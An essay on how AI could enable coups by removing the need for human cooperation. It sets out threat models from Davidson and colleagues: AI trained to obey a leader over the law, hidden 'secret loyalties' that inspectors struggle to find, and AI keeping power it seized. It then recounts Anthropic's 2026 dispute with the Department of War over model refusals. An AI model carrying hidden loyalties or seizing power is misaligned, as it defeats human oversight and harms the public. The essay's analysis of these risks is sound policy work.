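Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation in seizing power. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. A head of state might have the army's AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at the company that built the systems might give them a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to find. Or a few officials might have sole use of the most capable systems for long enough to overpower everyone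 else. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that even established democracies are at risk.

They recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best AI, and buying AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier.

A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use human beings to control it while it did so. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it had seized. Hobbes's question about what shall force the army also applies to an army of machines. This might deter a careful plotter, but many plotters in history have been careless.

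### How much was cooperation worth?

Human cooperation kept many tyrannies going. La Boétie himself observed that people whose parents were forced to submit obey without regret. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government took grain from Ukraine while millions starved, and it stayed in power because it depended more on the grain collectors than on the people who were starving. The Nazi functionaries who called themselves cogs at their trials had cooperated too.

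A state's need for its subjects' labor was a weak check on how it treated them. Even Stalin's government needed a harvest in 1933, so it lent some grain back to the villages. A government with machines that could farm the land without the villagers would not have had that reason to keep any of them alive.

A more hopeful objection is that law and elections may hold up without economic leverage. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in most democracies protect their pensions, largely because they vote. But votes protect people only if the losers leave office, which has depended on officials, police and soldiers accepting the count. If AI systems guarded a president who lost, it would depend on whether they obeyed the law or the president. A country could build them to obey the law, but it would have to do so before the first disputed election for the objection to hold.

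States will also need people for years, because AI agents are much better at paperwork than at searching a house or mending a power line. But a ruler could come to need far fewer people. Those still needed, such as chip engineers and power-station staff, would have more leverage than before, and everyone else would have less. The plotter described by Davidson and colleagues might need a few hundred people, whereas earlier plotters needed thousands.

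The last objection is that AI systems might themselves refuse orders. Developers already train them to decline some requests, and a refusal shared by every copy could be more reliable than a frightened conscript's conscience. But the developer would then have power over the army, much as a firm that supplies a tax office's AI has power over tax collection.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

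An American dispute in 2026 tested how far a developer's refusal can limit a state. This account draws mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

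In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons cannot be trusted to show the "critical judgment" of trained troops. He also said the law on surveillance had fallen behind, because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

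On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) says that news of a Pentagon agreement with OpenAI came at about the same time. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* adds that Elon Musk's xAI soon agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems.

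Anthropic's refusal therefore did not deprive the government of AI, though replacing Claude would take months. The company was like a single soldier who refuses to fire when the officer can turn to the next man. Soldiers stop a government when many of them refuse together. No other large supplier joined Anthropic, but Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that more than a hundred Google workers had asked their company for similar limits, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic.

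Anthropic's refusal also differed from that of a soldier, who sees the people in front of him and decides whether to shoot. Anthropic refused two categories of use in advance, and the California court recorded that the company's limits on the department were "purely contractual". The company could not enforce them technically or see what the department did with the model. Amodei did not want the soldier's role, and wrote that operational decisions belong to the military.

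A model that declined an order during an operation would be more like a soldier who refuses, and that possibility counted against Anthropic in court. The company had challenged the label under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label two to one under a broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, and that the judges found this fear reasonable. Part of the evidence was that the ordinary commercial model had declined some prompts at the CDC, the public health agency.

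Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that training alone was enough, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. On that reasoning, a government may treat any trained reluctance as a defect and buy a model without it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

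Seventeen former security officials made a similar complaint in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sided with the government after the California decision, arguing that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

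Thayer's argument has force whatever one thinks of the label, because nobody elected Anthropic. Soldiers who refuse are at least a cross-section of the country, and they refuse at some risk to themselves. But Thayer's argument is a better case for choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, than for punishing Anthropic. The dispute was still open in November. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government had asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

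The case also shows a problem with Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy from several suppliers. Having several suppliers protects a state from one that plans a coup, but it weakens any supplier that refuses to help a president carry one out, since he needs only one that will agree. Congress could avoid this by writing limits like Anthropic's into law, so that they bound every supplier. Somebody would then have to check that the army's systems obeyed the law and report any that did not. If AI systems did the checking too, the state would have to trust their developers, so this is a job for which it would still need people who can refuse orders.
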